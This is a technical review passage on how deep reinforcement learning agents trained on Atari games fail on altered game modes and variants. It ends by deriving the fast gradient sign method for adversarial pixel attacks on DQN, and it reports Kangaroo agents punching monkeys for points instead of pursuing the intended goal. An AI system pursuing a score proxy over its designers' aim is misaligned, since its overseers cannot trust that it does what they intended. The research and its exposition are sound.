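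In *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a PPO agent several image-processing networks that had already learned to pick out moving objects and other features from recorded Breakout screens. The weights of these networks stayed fixed, and the agent learned only how to combine their outputs and choose moves. The researchers then used HackAtari to recolor the paddle and bricks in all 25 combinations of five colors. On the recolored games, an ordinary PPO agent averaged about 12 to 14 points, and the agent with the fixed networks averaged about 43 to 46. The second agent still lost most of its skill, since it scores well over 300 on the original game.

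The direction of a brightness change may matter as well as its size. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) studied this outside Atari in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, using 247 PPO agents that controlled a simulated human arm. The agents saw grayscale images and had to point at a target or follow it. The researchers trained them with different brightness levels for the objects and the background, then tested them on new levels. Keeping the same order of brightness mattered more than matching the exact training values. If the target had been darker than the background in training, the agents coped best when it remained darker, even if its brightness changed.

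Agents trained with black objects or a black background were an exception. They often did very well in training and then failed after small changes. Selder and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned a shortcut, treating every pixel with a value above zero as part of an object. This works perfectly on a black background but fails once the background turns gray. Selder and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they trained most configurations only once.

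Breakout has a black background too, and the shortcut would explain why a few lines or a single rectangle behind the bricks could ruin the play of Gamrian and Goldberg's agent, since the agent would treat them as objects. The order of brightness could also explain the result in Boxing. The player's fighter is normally white and the opponent black, on a green ring. If a red fighter is darker than the ring, both fighters are darker than the background, when normally only the opponent is. But keeping the order of brightness is not enough to protect an Atari agent, since DQN scored 4 in Breakout with a red paddle and ball that were still brighter than the black behind them.

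## Measuring overfitting with Atari's built-in game modes

Researchers chose the raised paddle and the recolored fighter to find out whether agents would fail. Researchers who choose changes this way can keep trying until one breaks the agent, so the failures they report may not be typical. The game variants built into many Atari cartridges mostly avoid this problem, because Atari's designers made them for people, decades before DQN. Players picked a variant with a "game select" switch and set the difficulty with a second switch. Several manuals advise players to get good at the basic game before moving on to the others, so a person's skill should carry over.

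Researchers write m1d0 for mode 1 at difficulty 0, and the default game is m0d0. The newer version of the Arcade Learning Environment can set both the mode and the difficulty, so researchers don't have to edit the image or, as HackAtari does, the console's memory. The modes aren't a perfectly neutral test, because researchers choose which ones to report and the game designers meant many of them to be harder than the default.

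### Scores on unfamiliar modes

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, a quarter of the usual length. They then tested these agents on other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents on each of those modes, also for 50 million frames. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Game and mode | What differs from the default | Trained on the default | Trained on this mode |
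|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m4d0 | car speeds vary | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway m1d0 | heavier traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway m1d1 | heavier traffic, and a hit sends the chicken back to the curb | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Breakout m12d0 | bricks invisible except briefly after a hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Hero m1d0 | play starts at a later level | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero m2d0 | play starts at a still later level | 33.9 | 326.1 |
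| Space Invaders m1d0 | shields move | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | shields move, wider cannon | 140.4 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | shields move, invisible aliens | 179.0 | 518.0 |

Freeway m4d0, in which the cars' speeds vary, is the clearest case of overfitting. Agents trained on the default mode averaged 31.4 crossings on that mode and 15.8 on m4d0. Agents trained on m4d0 reached 29.9 on it, so the mode is barely harder for a DQN, and difficulty can't explain why the score halved.

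The agent may misjudge the gaps between cars in m4d0 because it did not learn to use their speeds. The network could work out the speeds from its four stacked images, but if the cars in a lane always go at the same speed in training, the agent can time its crossing from their positions alone.

The default-trained agents also did poorly in Space Invaders with moving shields, scoring about a third of what a DQN can learn to score there. The gap was even larger in m1d0 of Hero, a game in which the player flies through mine shafts to rescue trapped miners. But the size of that gap is very uncertain, because the scores of agents trained on that mode varied widely (a standard deviation of 1,755 around an average of 1,425).

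The agents lost least in Breakout, where they kept about two-thirds of the comparison score although the bricks were almost never visible. The 24-point difference is also smaller than the comparison runs' standard deviation of 32. This result fits the HackAtari result with red bricks better than it fits Beylier and colleagues' finding that DQN depends heavily on the bricks.

### Modes that DQN can't learn

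The other two Freeway modes are poor evidence of overfitting, even though they look like the worst failures. In m1d1, agents trained on the mode itself never got a chicken across. In m1d0, they averaged 4.8 crossings with a standard deviation of 9.3, roughly what one successful run and four complete failures would produce. A drop from 31.4 to 0.2 therefore reflects both what the agent failed to carry over and the fact that DQN usually fails in that mode even when trained on it.

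The likely reason for the second is that Freeway gives no reward until the chicken has crossed all ten lanes. An untrained agent moves at random, and in heavy traffic it may almost never get across. Without a reward, none of its Q-values rise, so it keeps moving at random. Hero m2d0 has a similar problem. Even agents trained on it scored only about 326 points, so the default-trained agents' low score there is weak evidence of what they had learned on the default mode.

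### The rise and fall in Freeway

Final scores don't show when an agent became too specialized, so Farebrother and colleagues also tested their Freeway agents at regular intervals during training, using modes the agents weren't training on. Scores on an unfamiliar mode rose at first and later fell, while scores on the default mode kept improving.

The drop in the agent's score on the unfamiliar mode during training is better evidence of overfitting than any single low score, because the mode's difficulty stayed the same and only the policy changed. Something the agent learned late in training raised its score on the default mode but lowered it on the unfamiliar one.

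In Freeway, the agent probably overfits to the default mode's traffic. It first has to learn that going up is good, which is true in every mode. A program that only repeats the single best action averages 5.0 crossings even in the heavy traffic of m1d0. After that, the agent can improve only by learning when to wait and when to go. If it learns this timing from the default mode's traffic, then in other modes it will stop when no car is coming and walk into cars it doesn't expect.

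Stopping training when performance in another mode peaked would have given a more general agent, but the default-mode score doesn't show when that happens. Finding the peak would require testing on another mode, and that mode would then no longer be a fair test.

### Regularization and fine-tuning

Supervised learning has standard remedies for overfitting, known together as regularization, which DQN's designers had not used. Farebrother and colleagues added two of them. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units in each training update, so the network can't let its output hang on any one of them. The other remedy, called L2 regularization, adds a penalty on large weights to the quantity that training minimizes:

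training loss = error in the Q-values + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network with large weights can produce very different Q-values for two nearly identical screens. With the penalty, training keeps a weight large only if doing so reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

Regularization lowered the agents' score on default Freeway from 31.4 to 25.9. In m4d0 it raised the zero-shot score from 15.8 to 20.6, so the regularized agents kept about 80% of their default score, compared with about 50% without regularization. In m1d0 the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8, which is hardly more than the 5.0 scored by the program that repeats one action, so the regularized agents may have been doing little more than walking upward. In Space Invaders m1d0 the average rose from 259 to 456, with a wide spread between runs, and in Breakout it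 fell from 43 to 31.

The results are more impressive when the agents can keep learning. Farebrother and colleagues started with the weights from default training and trained them for another 50 million frames on the new mode. In Freeway m1d0, agents that started from regularized weights reached 25.4 crossings, while agents trained on m1d0 from scratch for 100 million frames, the same total amount of play, averaged 7.5.

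Most of that advantage comes from having played the default mode. Agents that started from unregularized weights also reached 22.5 after 50 million frames. Regularization mattered more early on. After 10 million frames, the agents with regularized weights scored 20.2 and the others 2.9. If DQN fails at m1d0 because it never finds a reward by chance, an agent that already walks upward has a large head start, whether or not its network has learned anything general about traffic. Fine-tuning didn't always beat training from scratch. In Hero m1d0, agents scored about 500 points starting from unregularized weights and about 4,100 from regularized ones, compared with about 5,000 after training from scratch for 100 million frames.

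These results are more encouraging than those from Gamrian and Goldberg's altered backgrounds, where fine-tuning never beat training from scratch. Later work also suggests that a game's modes are closely related. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared ways of pre-training a network on a set of games before fine-tuning it. Methods that learn about a game's rewards did best on both the original games and new modes of those games, and the study concludes that a change of mode hardly counts as a new environment. Pre-training on many games at once also helps. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) reports that a network trained on the default modes of 40 games adapted to unseen modes much better than a single-game DQN with 16 times as much data.

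This is consistent with the zero-shot scores. Much of what a network has learned can be useful in a new mode, even if the network chooses bad moves there until further training adjusts its Q-values.

### Every mode of three games

Farebrother and colleagues picked nine modes, and their DQN couldn't learn some of them. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues at DeepMind addressed both problems by using a stronger agent, Rainbow-IQN, and every combination of mode and difficulty in Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, 72 games in all. Rainbow-IQN adds several improvements to DQN and predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only their average.

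They trained agents on each of the 72 games for 200 million steps, with sticky actions, and called them the experts for those games. Then they measured a visiting agent against the local expert:

transfer score = 100 × (visiting agent's score) / (local expert's score)

A mode that is hard for every agent lowers both scores, so the percentage largely removes the effect of difficulty. But the experts are often far from perfect, so a visitor can score above 100%. The formula also doesn't subtract what random play would earn, which inflates a visitor's percentage in Space Invaders, where even random shots hit something.

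The default experts did better on unfamiliar games than the 2018 results might suggest. Transfer was highest in Breakout. In "Timed Breakout", the ball and paddle behave exactly as in the default game, but the screen shows the elapsed seconds instead of the score. Default experts sometimes beat agents trained on the timed game itself. An agent that had only memorized whole screens should have had trouble with the changed digits.

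On most games, however, agents tested in a mode they hadn't trained in did worse than agents trained in that mode, and the size of the gap depended on what the designers had changed. The largest effects came from denser traffic in Freeway, different scoring and bouncing rules in Breakout, and the difficulty switch in Space Invaders, which only widens the player's cannon. The changes also interacted, so knowing how much an agent loses to faster bombs and to invisible aliens separately isn't enough to predict its score when a game has both. Rusu and colleagues ran this analysis on raw scores, so some of the effect of traffic, for example, may come from dense traffic being harder for any agent.

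They then tested every expert on every variant of its game and put the scores in a grid for each game, with a column per expert and a row per variant. Many scores off the diagonal were high, so experts could often play variants other than their own. In Freeway, for example, experts from either difficulty setting played well on the other, even though a hit knocks the chicken back one lane in one setting and all the way to the start in the other. The default game was often not the best preparation for a given variant.

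Suppose each episode on a variant is played by one of the three best experts from other variants, chosen at random. In all three games, the median score is then above 40% of the score of the expert trained on that variant. This is more a ceiling than a method, because picking the three requires knowing how every expert scores on the new variant. But it shows that some trained agents had learned policies that were useful on a variant they had not seen.

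Rainbow-IQN learned Freeway variants to a substantial level from scratch, even in runs of only 10 million steps, so DQN's failure in heavy traffic seems to come from the 2018 agent and its settings rather than from the task. In most variants of the three games, fine-tuning an expert from the default game for 10 million steps gave better results than both zero-shot play and training from scratch for the same number of steps, though the gains were very uneven.

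A weakness of the study is that its figures come from good training runs rather than typical ones. Rusu and colleagues tried many training settings for each variant, with two random seeds per setting, and reported the three best agents. They did this so that a badly chosen setting wouldn't make a variant look unlearnable.

### Amidar from positions the agent never reached

A new mode changes many things at once for the whole length of a game. It also doesn't show how well an agent knows the game it trained on. Witty and colleagues studied this with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and scores the first time they cover each line segment. Touching one of five enemies ends the episode. The researchers wrote their own copy of the game, Intervenidar, in which they could move or remove individual objects before play began. Their agent was an improved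 DQN.

They sort the situations in a game, which they call states, by whether the agent could have met them:

- On-policy states are the ones the agent gets into by following its own policy from the normal start.
- Off-policy states are ones that some other way of playing would reach, but this agent's doesn't.
- Unreachable states obey the rules of the game, but no sequence of moves leads to them from the normal start. A board with one segment already filled at the first moment of play is an example.

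Ordinary Atari scores measure only on-policy play, which Witty and colleagues call repetition. They call good play from off-policy states interpolation and good play from unreachable states extrapolation. In each case they ask for two things:

|reward the network predicts − reward the agent gets| < δ

best possible reward − reward the agent gets < β

Here δ and β are small numbers. The first condition rules out an agent that does well despite inaccurate Q-values, and the second rules out one that correctly predicts its own failure. Nobody knows the best possible reward in Amidar, so in practice the researchers compared rewards across agents and conditions and measured the prediction error directly.

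To produce off-policy states, the researchers had four people play 30 games each, and the agent took over from positions 100 to 900 steps into those games. They also had it take over from a differently trained agent, or from itself after 10 or 20 random moves. To produce unreachable states, they made one change to the starting board: filling one to four segments, adding a new segment, starting the player somewhere else, moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, or removing one to four enemies.

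In the opening example, filling a single segment brought the player slightly closer to finishing the level, yet the agent collected about a tenth of its usual reward. Filled segments and new starting positions hurt performance the most overall. The agent mostly stood still, and an enemy often caught it before it had covered a single segment.

Difficulty doesn't explain these failures. An agent that trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of the baseline agent's reward, and one that trained with random starting positions earned 90%. An agent that trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, even though fewer enemies should make the game safer. This last comparison is therefore as unhelpful as the one for Freeway m1d1.

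When the agent played badly, the network's reward predictions were also wrong. On the normal board, its errors were small, and overestimates and underestimates were about equally common. From off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated the reward, and the overestimates were larger when the agent earned less. Witty and colleagues also compared the outputs of the network's last layer on test boards with its outputs during training. The outputs least like any from training came from the boards where the agent did worst.

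Littman concludes in his slides on the work, *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*, that the agent had learned a path rather than principles. He also describes a test that blurs parts of the screen to see which affect the agent's choices and predictions. The parts that mattered were the player and the score. The score is irrelevant to which way a player should turn, but an agent following a memorized route could use it to track how far along the route it was.

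The study's Amidar setup made this kind of memorizing easy. Every game started from the same position, the enemies followed a fixed timetable, and there were no sticky actions, so only the agent's exploration made one training game differ from the next.

More varied training did help. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random moves scored almost twice as much as the baseline when it started from human positions and from all the unreachable states, and it beat the baseline in every other condition too. With a shifted enemy, it scored close to an agent trained on exactly that change. Halving the fully connected layer helped somewhat. Longer training raised the score on the normal board but slightly reduced it elsewhere, a weaker version of the pattern in Freeway.

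Witty and colleagues then gave the enemies a new movement rule, froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network for 25 million steps. The agents that had played best on altered boards were not consistently the best at learning this modified game. Random opening moves had made their play less brittle, but apparently had not given them visual features more useful for a different version of Amidar.

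## Easier games that trained agents play worse

Freeway with dense traffic is so hard for DQN that we can infer little from a low score about what the agent learned in the default mode. Blüml and colleagues avoid this problem by making games easier. If an agent scores lower on an easier game, difficulty can't be the cause, so it must be what the agent learned.

A variant of a game counts as easier if people who have practiced the original do at least as well on it. This definition leaves a gap in the argument, because a change can make a game easier for people while removing points that an agent had learned to collect. The change to Pong, at least, doesn't remove any points.

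### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the game's program moves the left one. Each side scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21.

In Pong, the program that controls the opponent moves the left paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball, and an agent can tell the ball's height from that paddle alone. Suppose the opponent hits the ball from row 60 and the ball reaches the agent's side at row 120, farther down the screen. In the ordinary game, the opponent follows the ball down and is close to row 120 when it arrives, so an agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's is in the right place. But if the opponent stays at row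 60 after its shot, the same agent waits at row 60 and the ball passes well below its paddle.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this shortcut with agents whose decisions a person can read. Each agent starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed functions use the list to compute numbers such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these numbers, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right if the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

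In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. So Delfosse and colleagues examined how the opponent moves, and found a correlation of over 99% between its height and the ball's. They suggest that the agent came to rely on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation is uncertain, because the agent's list of objects came from the console's memory, not the picture.

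The researchers then tested whether agents that learn from pixels depend on the opponent too. Their PPO agents, which used DQN's type of network and trained for 20 million frames, averaged 16.4 on ordinary Pong. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, the agents did about as badly as random play. DQN agents' scores dropped similarly.

Saliency maps had not revealed this. A saliency map, or importance map, shows how strongly each part of the screen affects an agent's choice. The maps for PPO and DQN highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player. But a map shows only that a region matters, not what the agent uses it for. An agent that watches the opponent to decide where to aim could produce much the same map as one that watches it to locate the ball.

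Delfosse and colleagues also remedied the problem in their readable agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for agents given the opponent's position, so a player can do well without it. They could also play against the invisible opponent, but that was bound to work, since hiding the opponent didn't change their input.

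Blüml and colleagues ran a related test on agents trained for 200 million frames. When the ball moves toward the agent, HackAtari freezes the opponent's Pong paddle until the agent hits the ball, by overwriting the paddle's height with its previous value. This should make the game easier, because the ball and the agent's own paddle behave as before and the opponent has less time to get into position. DQN's score nevertheless fell from 19 to −15, roughly from winning 21–2 to losing 21–6. PPO fell from 18 to −15, while IMPALA, which was weaker to begin with, fell only from 9 to 6.

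The evidence that pixel agents use this shortcut is indirect. The readable tree belonged to a different kind of agent, and the saliency maps suggest that the ball has some influence on DQN's choices. DQN also never saw a frozen opponent in training while the ball was coming toward its paddle, so the unfamiliar picture might distort its Q-values in some other way. Recording where DQN's paddle goes would help separate the two explanations. If DQN uses the opponent to locate the ball, its paddle should move to the frozen paddle's height.

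### How to measure the change

A drop of 34 points means something different in Pong than in Kangaroo, where scores run into the thousands. To compare games, Blüml and colleagues measure how much of its lead over random play an agent loses:

original lead = original score − random play's score on the original game

altered lead = altered score − random play's score on the altered game

performance change = (altered lead − original lead) / |original lead|

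Zero means no change, and −100% means the agent does no better than random play on the altered game. Subtracting each version's own random-play score matters because some variants yield more points for any player.

In Pong, random play scores −20.62 on both versions. DQN's lead is 19 + 20.62 = 39.62 on the original and −15 + 20.62 = 5.62 on the variant, which gives

(5.62 − 39.62) / 39.62 = −0.86, or −86%.

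The people in the study by Blüml and colleagues averaged −15.19 on the original and −12.2 on the variant, so their leads were 5.43 and 8.42:

(8.42 − 5.43) / 5.43 = 0.55, or +55%.

These two percentages make people look much better at Pong than they were. People gained only three points, a 55% increase because their original lead was so small. For DQN, the same three points would have been an increase of less than 8%.

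The measure can give even stranger results for a player who scores close to random. In Boxing, people averaged −2.75 on the original and −0.93 on the variant, while random play scored 1.50 and 1.06. People did worse than random play both times, yet the formula gives them an improvement of 53%. In Bowling, DQN's score rose from 34 to 41 when only two pins were left standing in each frame, but random play rose from 63 to 90, so the formula gives DQN a loss of 70%. The random score of 63 is also doubtful, because the paper lists a figure of 23 from earlier work, which would make DQN's loss over 500%.

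### People and DQN on the same variants

The study of human players covered 15 games, with one variant of each. Each participant practiced one game online for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. They received £7, plus up to £3 for high scores. Blüml and colleagues avoided recruiting professional gamers, who might do well on any game without having to adapt.

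Of the people who signed up, 160 finished. The researchers excluded those who had clearly stopped playing or reported technical problems. The paper gives the final number of participants as 128 in two places and 134 in another, with at least eight people per game.

Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The table shows six of them beside DQN, with changes calculated from the published averages.

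| Game and change | People, original | People, altered | Change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 | 35.8 | +99% | 27 | 0 | −102% |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 1,373 | 7,540 | +479% | 5,431 | 198 | −96% |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 460 | 2,431 | +429% | 9,669 | 19 | −100% |
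| Seaquest, enemies removed | 2,626 | 12,192 | +377% | 5,916 | 268 | −95% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 | 674 | −37% | 4,232 | 602 | −90% |

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping across drifting blocks of ice. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to the top floor to rescue her joey, and in Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and shoots at sharks and enemy submarines. In these three games and in Freeway, DQN scored well above the human players on the original and far below them on the variant. This reversal is stronger evidence than the percentages because it doesn't depend on the formula used to calculate them.

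DQN didn't fall far below human scores in every modified game. When the shields in Space Invaders moved three pixels, it lost most of its score but still made 475 points, compared with 287 for people. It also finished close to the human average in Ms. Pac-Man. The new maze in that game isn't a simplification by the study's own definition, since people's scores fell too. Blüml and colleagues suggest that participants were tired by then, or had learned safe routes that the new maze didn't have. DQN lost a much larger share of its lead than people did, but this is ordinary evidence of poor transfer and doesn't rule out that the new maze is harder.

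A weakness of the study is that everyone played the variant last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original, and beginners improve quickly. A control group that played the original twice would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it in Freeway and Frostbite, where these beginners did better on the variant than professional testers had done on the original (the testers scored 29.6 crossings and 4,335 points, respectively). It could explain more of the gain in Pong, where the averages were close and their confidence intervals overlapped widely.

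People may also have known what to expect, whereas the agents received only the new screens. The sample instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars have stopped. But the consent form describes the changes as unknown, and the researchers asked participants afterward what they thought had changed, so it's unclear how much the players knew beforehand.

The beginners also had little skill to lose, so their scores can't show whether a skilled player would do worse on the variants. In Boxing they scored about as well as random play, and in Pong they finished at −12.2, not far from DQN's −15. A professional tester scored 14.6 on ordinary Pong, but the study didn't test a player that good against the frozen opponent. Given how the variant works, such a player would probably still win.

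### Why an easier game can cost an agent points

The gap in the argument matters most in Kangaroo and Seaquest. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns points. Delfosse and colleagues observe that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor punching them instead of climbing to the joey, because this brings a higher total score. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safer, but it also removes such an agent's main source of points. DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19, and PPO's from 13,525 to 0.

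Punching monkeys wasn't a mistake for an agent trained only on points. A person who reads that the aim is to rescue the joey will climb when the monkeys disappear, but the agent's only information about the aim was the score. Its failure shows that it learned to do something other than what the game's designers intended, not that it misjudges positions or fails to recognize objects. When Delfosse and colleagues gave their readable agents an extra reward for getting closer to the joey, those agents completed the level.

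Something similar may have happened in Seaquest. Without enemies, players can't earn points for shooting them, and the score from random play falls from 70 to zero. People still scored over 12,000 in other ways, but an agent that had earned most of its score by shooting might never have learned those ways well enough.

Some variants change how many points an action is worth but not how the game looks. In one version of River Raid, which wasn't part of the human study, shooting a fuel depot subtracts 80 points instead of adding 20. DQN's score dropped from 14,030 to 5,530. Even an agent that understood the original game perfectly would lose points, because it has no way to know about the new rule.

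Freeway doesn't have this problem, because the only way to score is still to cross the road. But when all the cars stop, a single bad choice can ruin an entire game. In normal traffic, an agent that waits for a car soon receives a different picture, because the car moves on. If the car is stopped, the agent's next input is almost identical, so it will probably wait again and may never leave that spot. Sticky actions don't help, since they only repeat the previous move. The test also replaced about one choice in a thousand with a random one, but that is only roughly two per game.

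A score of zero in this variant may therefore come from the agent repeating one wrong response to a still picture about 2,000 times. The agent may have learned when to wait by watching moving traffic, and its training never required it to recognize a car that would never move. It still failed to adapt to a change that gave people no trouble, but it lost less skill than the drop in score suggests.

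Other agents' results fit this explanation. The table below gives scores on the original games and several variants, including a second version of Freeway with stopped cars (labeled "edge" in HackAtari) and another that stops cars at random.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped ("edge") | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 | 33 → 0 |
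| Freeway, random cars stopped | 27 → 16 | 31 → 21 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 16 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies stopped | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | 55,411 → 68,684 |
| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 4,017 → 6,269 |

When all the cars stood still, most agents either crossed more often than in the original game or hardly crossed at all. IMPALA did well in the first version and badly in the second, and PPO did the reverse. When only some of the cars stopped, so the picture kept changing, every agent kept at least about half of its score. This would be expected if agents sometimes get stuck in front of a motionless car, but Blüml and colleagues did not test that explanation.

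Agents can also benefit from an easier game. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, DQN's score roughly quadrupled and IMPALA's rose more than fivefold, but PPO lost most of its points.

In Asterix, the player collects objects that cross the screen, and one variant replaces Asterix with Obelix. IMPALA scored 68 times as many points in the variant. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, since random play also rose from 219 points to 2,063, a factor of about 9. DQN's score fell even though the variant awards many more points.

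Such gains are exceptions. Even IMPALA, which lost the least of the pixel agents, saw its performance drop by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. The results from Blüml and colleagues support the claim that agents with high scores often can't take advantage of changes that help people. This is narrower than the claim in their paper's title, which says that deep reinforcement learning agents "are not even close to Human Intelligence". The reasons for the failures seem to differ between games: a misleading cue in Pong, a missing source of points in Kangaroo, and perhaps an endless wait in Freeway.

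### More variants with JAXtari

*JAXtari* extends this kind of test with 45 Atari games rewritten from scratch. HackAtari can change only values in the console's working memory, so it can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but can't move the ladders, whose positions aren't stored there. In JAXtari, researchers can edit the game's program, including the ladders, the movement rules and the rewards.

For the main experiment, the developers trained PPO agents from pixels on 15 of these games, with three training runs of 10 million steps per game. They then tested the agent from each run ten times on altered versions of its game, without further training. The variants included Pong with an opponent that freezes, Freeway with stationary cars, and Kangaroo without monkeys or falling coconuts. By the same performance-change formula, the agents scored lower on most variants and higher on only a few.

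The paper also reports the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction. The developers take the fact that this average was well above zero as a sign of consistent collapses. But gains raise it just as losses do, so only the average that keeps the plus and minus signs supports their conclusion.

The experiment broadens the evidence about PPO but provides no direct evidence about DQN, which the developers did not test. The agents trained for 10 million steps, or 40 million frames, which is a fifth of the usual amount. They also trained without sticky actions, so they may depend more on exact timing.

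The rewritten games aren't exact copies either. The developers compared them with the originals by having language models check the code against the games' manuals and having people play both versions side by side. PPO learned at a similar pace on both. Even so, *JAXtari* warns that small differences in implementation prevent researchers from simply moving a trained agent from one platform to the other, so differences that barely change the game for a person can apparently still matter to an agent.

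The developers also caution that not every modification is a fair test of generalization, because some change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy. One of their Kangaroo variants, for example, gives a negative reward for punching monkeys. They recommend reporting changes in appearance, movement and reward separately, and separating simplifications from harder variants. An overall average that included the River Raid variant in which fuel depots carry a penalty would not distinguish agents that play badly from agents that play as before but are scored differently.

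JAXtari's main advantage may be speed. It runs thousands of games at once on a graphics processor and reaches at least a million steps per second, compared with at most 360,000 for the fastest conventional version tested. Training PPO for 100 million steps took an average of 32 minutes from pixels and 8 minutes when the agent received the objects' positions.

At that speed, researchers could train a new agent on every variant, as Farebrother and colleagues did for a few game modes. Training one on Kangaroo without monkeys would show whether PPO can find the joey when there is nothing to punch. If it can't, the original agent's score of zero reflects both a reward that is hard to discover and a policy that didn't adapt.

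## How a small pixel perturbation is computed and what it does

An attacker can compute a harmful perturbation from the network's weights without knowing what objects are in the game, whereas researchers who raise a paddle or stop the cars in Freeway choose those changes by thinking about the game.

The 28,224 inputs can be changed in too many ways to test one by one. Even if each input could only become slightly brighter or darker, there would be 2^28,224 combinations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds an effective combination in a single step.

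### From a linear function to a perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as an attack on image classifiers. They began with a linear function, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker wants to raise g and may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Changing one input by an amount η changes g by that input's weight times η, whatever happens to the other inputs. The attacker can therefore treat each input separately, adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative:

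η = ε · sign(w)

Every input now pushes g in the same direction, and the total rise is

ε × n × (average size of a weight, ignoring its sign)

If the three weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and each input can change by at most 0.01, the changes are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and g rises by 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.008. With 28,224 weights of similar size, g would rise by about 75, even though no input changes by more than 0.01.

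A neural network isn't linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Training already computes gradients to find out how to adjust the network's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the inputs instead, at the cost of one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker also needs a loss J, a number that is higher when the network's output is worse. The perturbation is then

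η = ε · sign(gradient of J)

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave much like linear functions, but this is disputed. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its FGSM-perturbed version usually lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. Treating a network as linear is therefore a good way to compute a perturbation, but it only partly explains why the perturbation works.

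### Getting a gradient out of DQN

An image classifier's loss compares its output with the correct label, but a game screen doesn't come with a correct move. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained agent's preferred move is the right one. Their loss rises as the probability of that move falls:

J = −log(probability of the preferred move)

A3C and TRPO output probabilities, so the formula works for them directly. DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is equivalent to giving that action a probability of 1 and the others 0. In the earlier example, the Q-values were 0.81 for left, 0.79 for right and 0.35 for staying put. If a tiny change in the input raises the value for right to 0.80, the agent still goes left with probability 1, so the loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every input, and the formula returns no perturbation.

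Huang and colleagues solved this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

p(action) = e^Q(action) / (sum of e^Q over all actions)

In the example, left gets a probability of 0.383, right 0.375 and staying put 0.242. Now any change in a Q-value changes the loss slightly, and the gradient is

−0.617 × gradient of Q(left) + 0.375 × gradient of Q(right) + 0.242 × gradient of Q(stay)

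The perturbation that raises this loss lowers the value of going left and raises the values of the other two moves. Only the attacker uses the softmax, and the agent still chooses the move with the highest Q-value. The formula doesn't give the most efficient attack possible, because it also raises the value of staying put, when it would be enough for the value of going right to exceed that of going left.

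### Three ways to limit the change

The budget so far limits the change to each input. Huang and colleagues also tried two other rules, which they scaled so that all three allow the same amount of change when the attacker spreads it evenly over the n inputs:

- Maximum change: no input changes by more than ε.
- Euclidean change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε × √n.
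- Total change: the sizes of all the changes add up to at most ε × n.

With n = 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the Euclidean limit (ε√n) is 0.168 and the total limit (εn) is 28.2. Inputs range from 0 to 1, so the total limit lets the attacker turn about 28 inputs from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

To see what these budgets can do, consider the difference between the Q-values of two moves, and suppose its gradient has an average size of 0.02 per input. This figure is only an illustration. Under the maximum rule, the attacker can shift the difference by

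0.001 × 28,224 × 0.02 = 0.56

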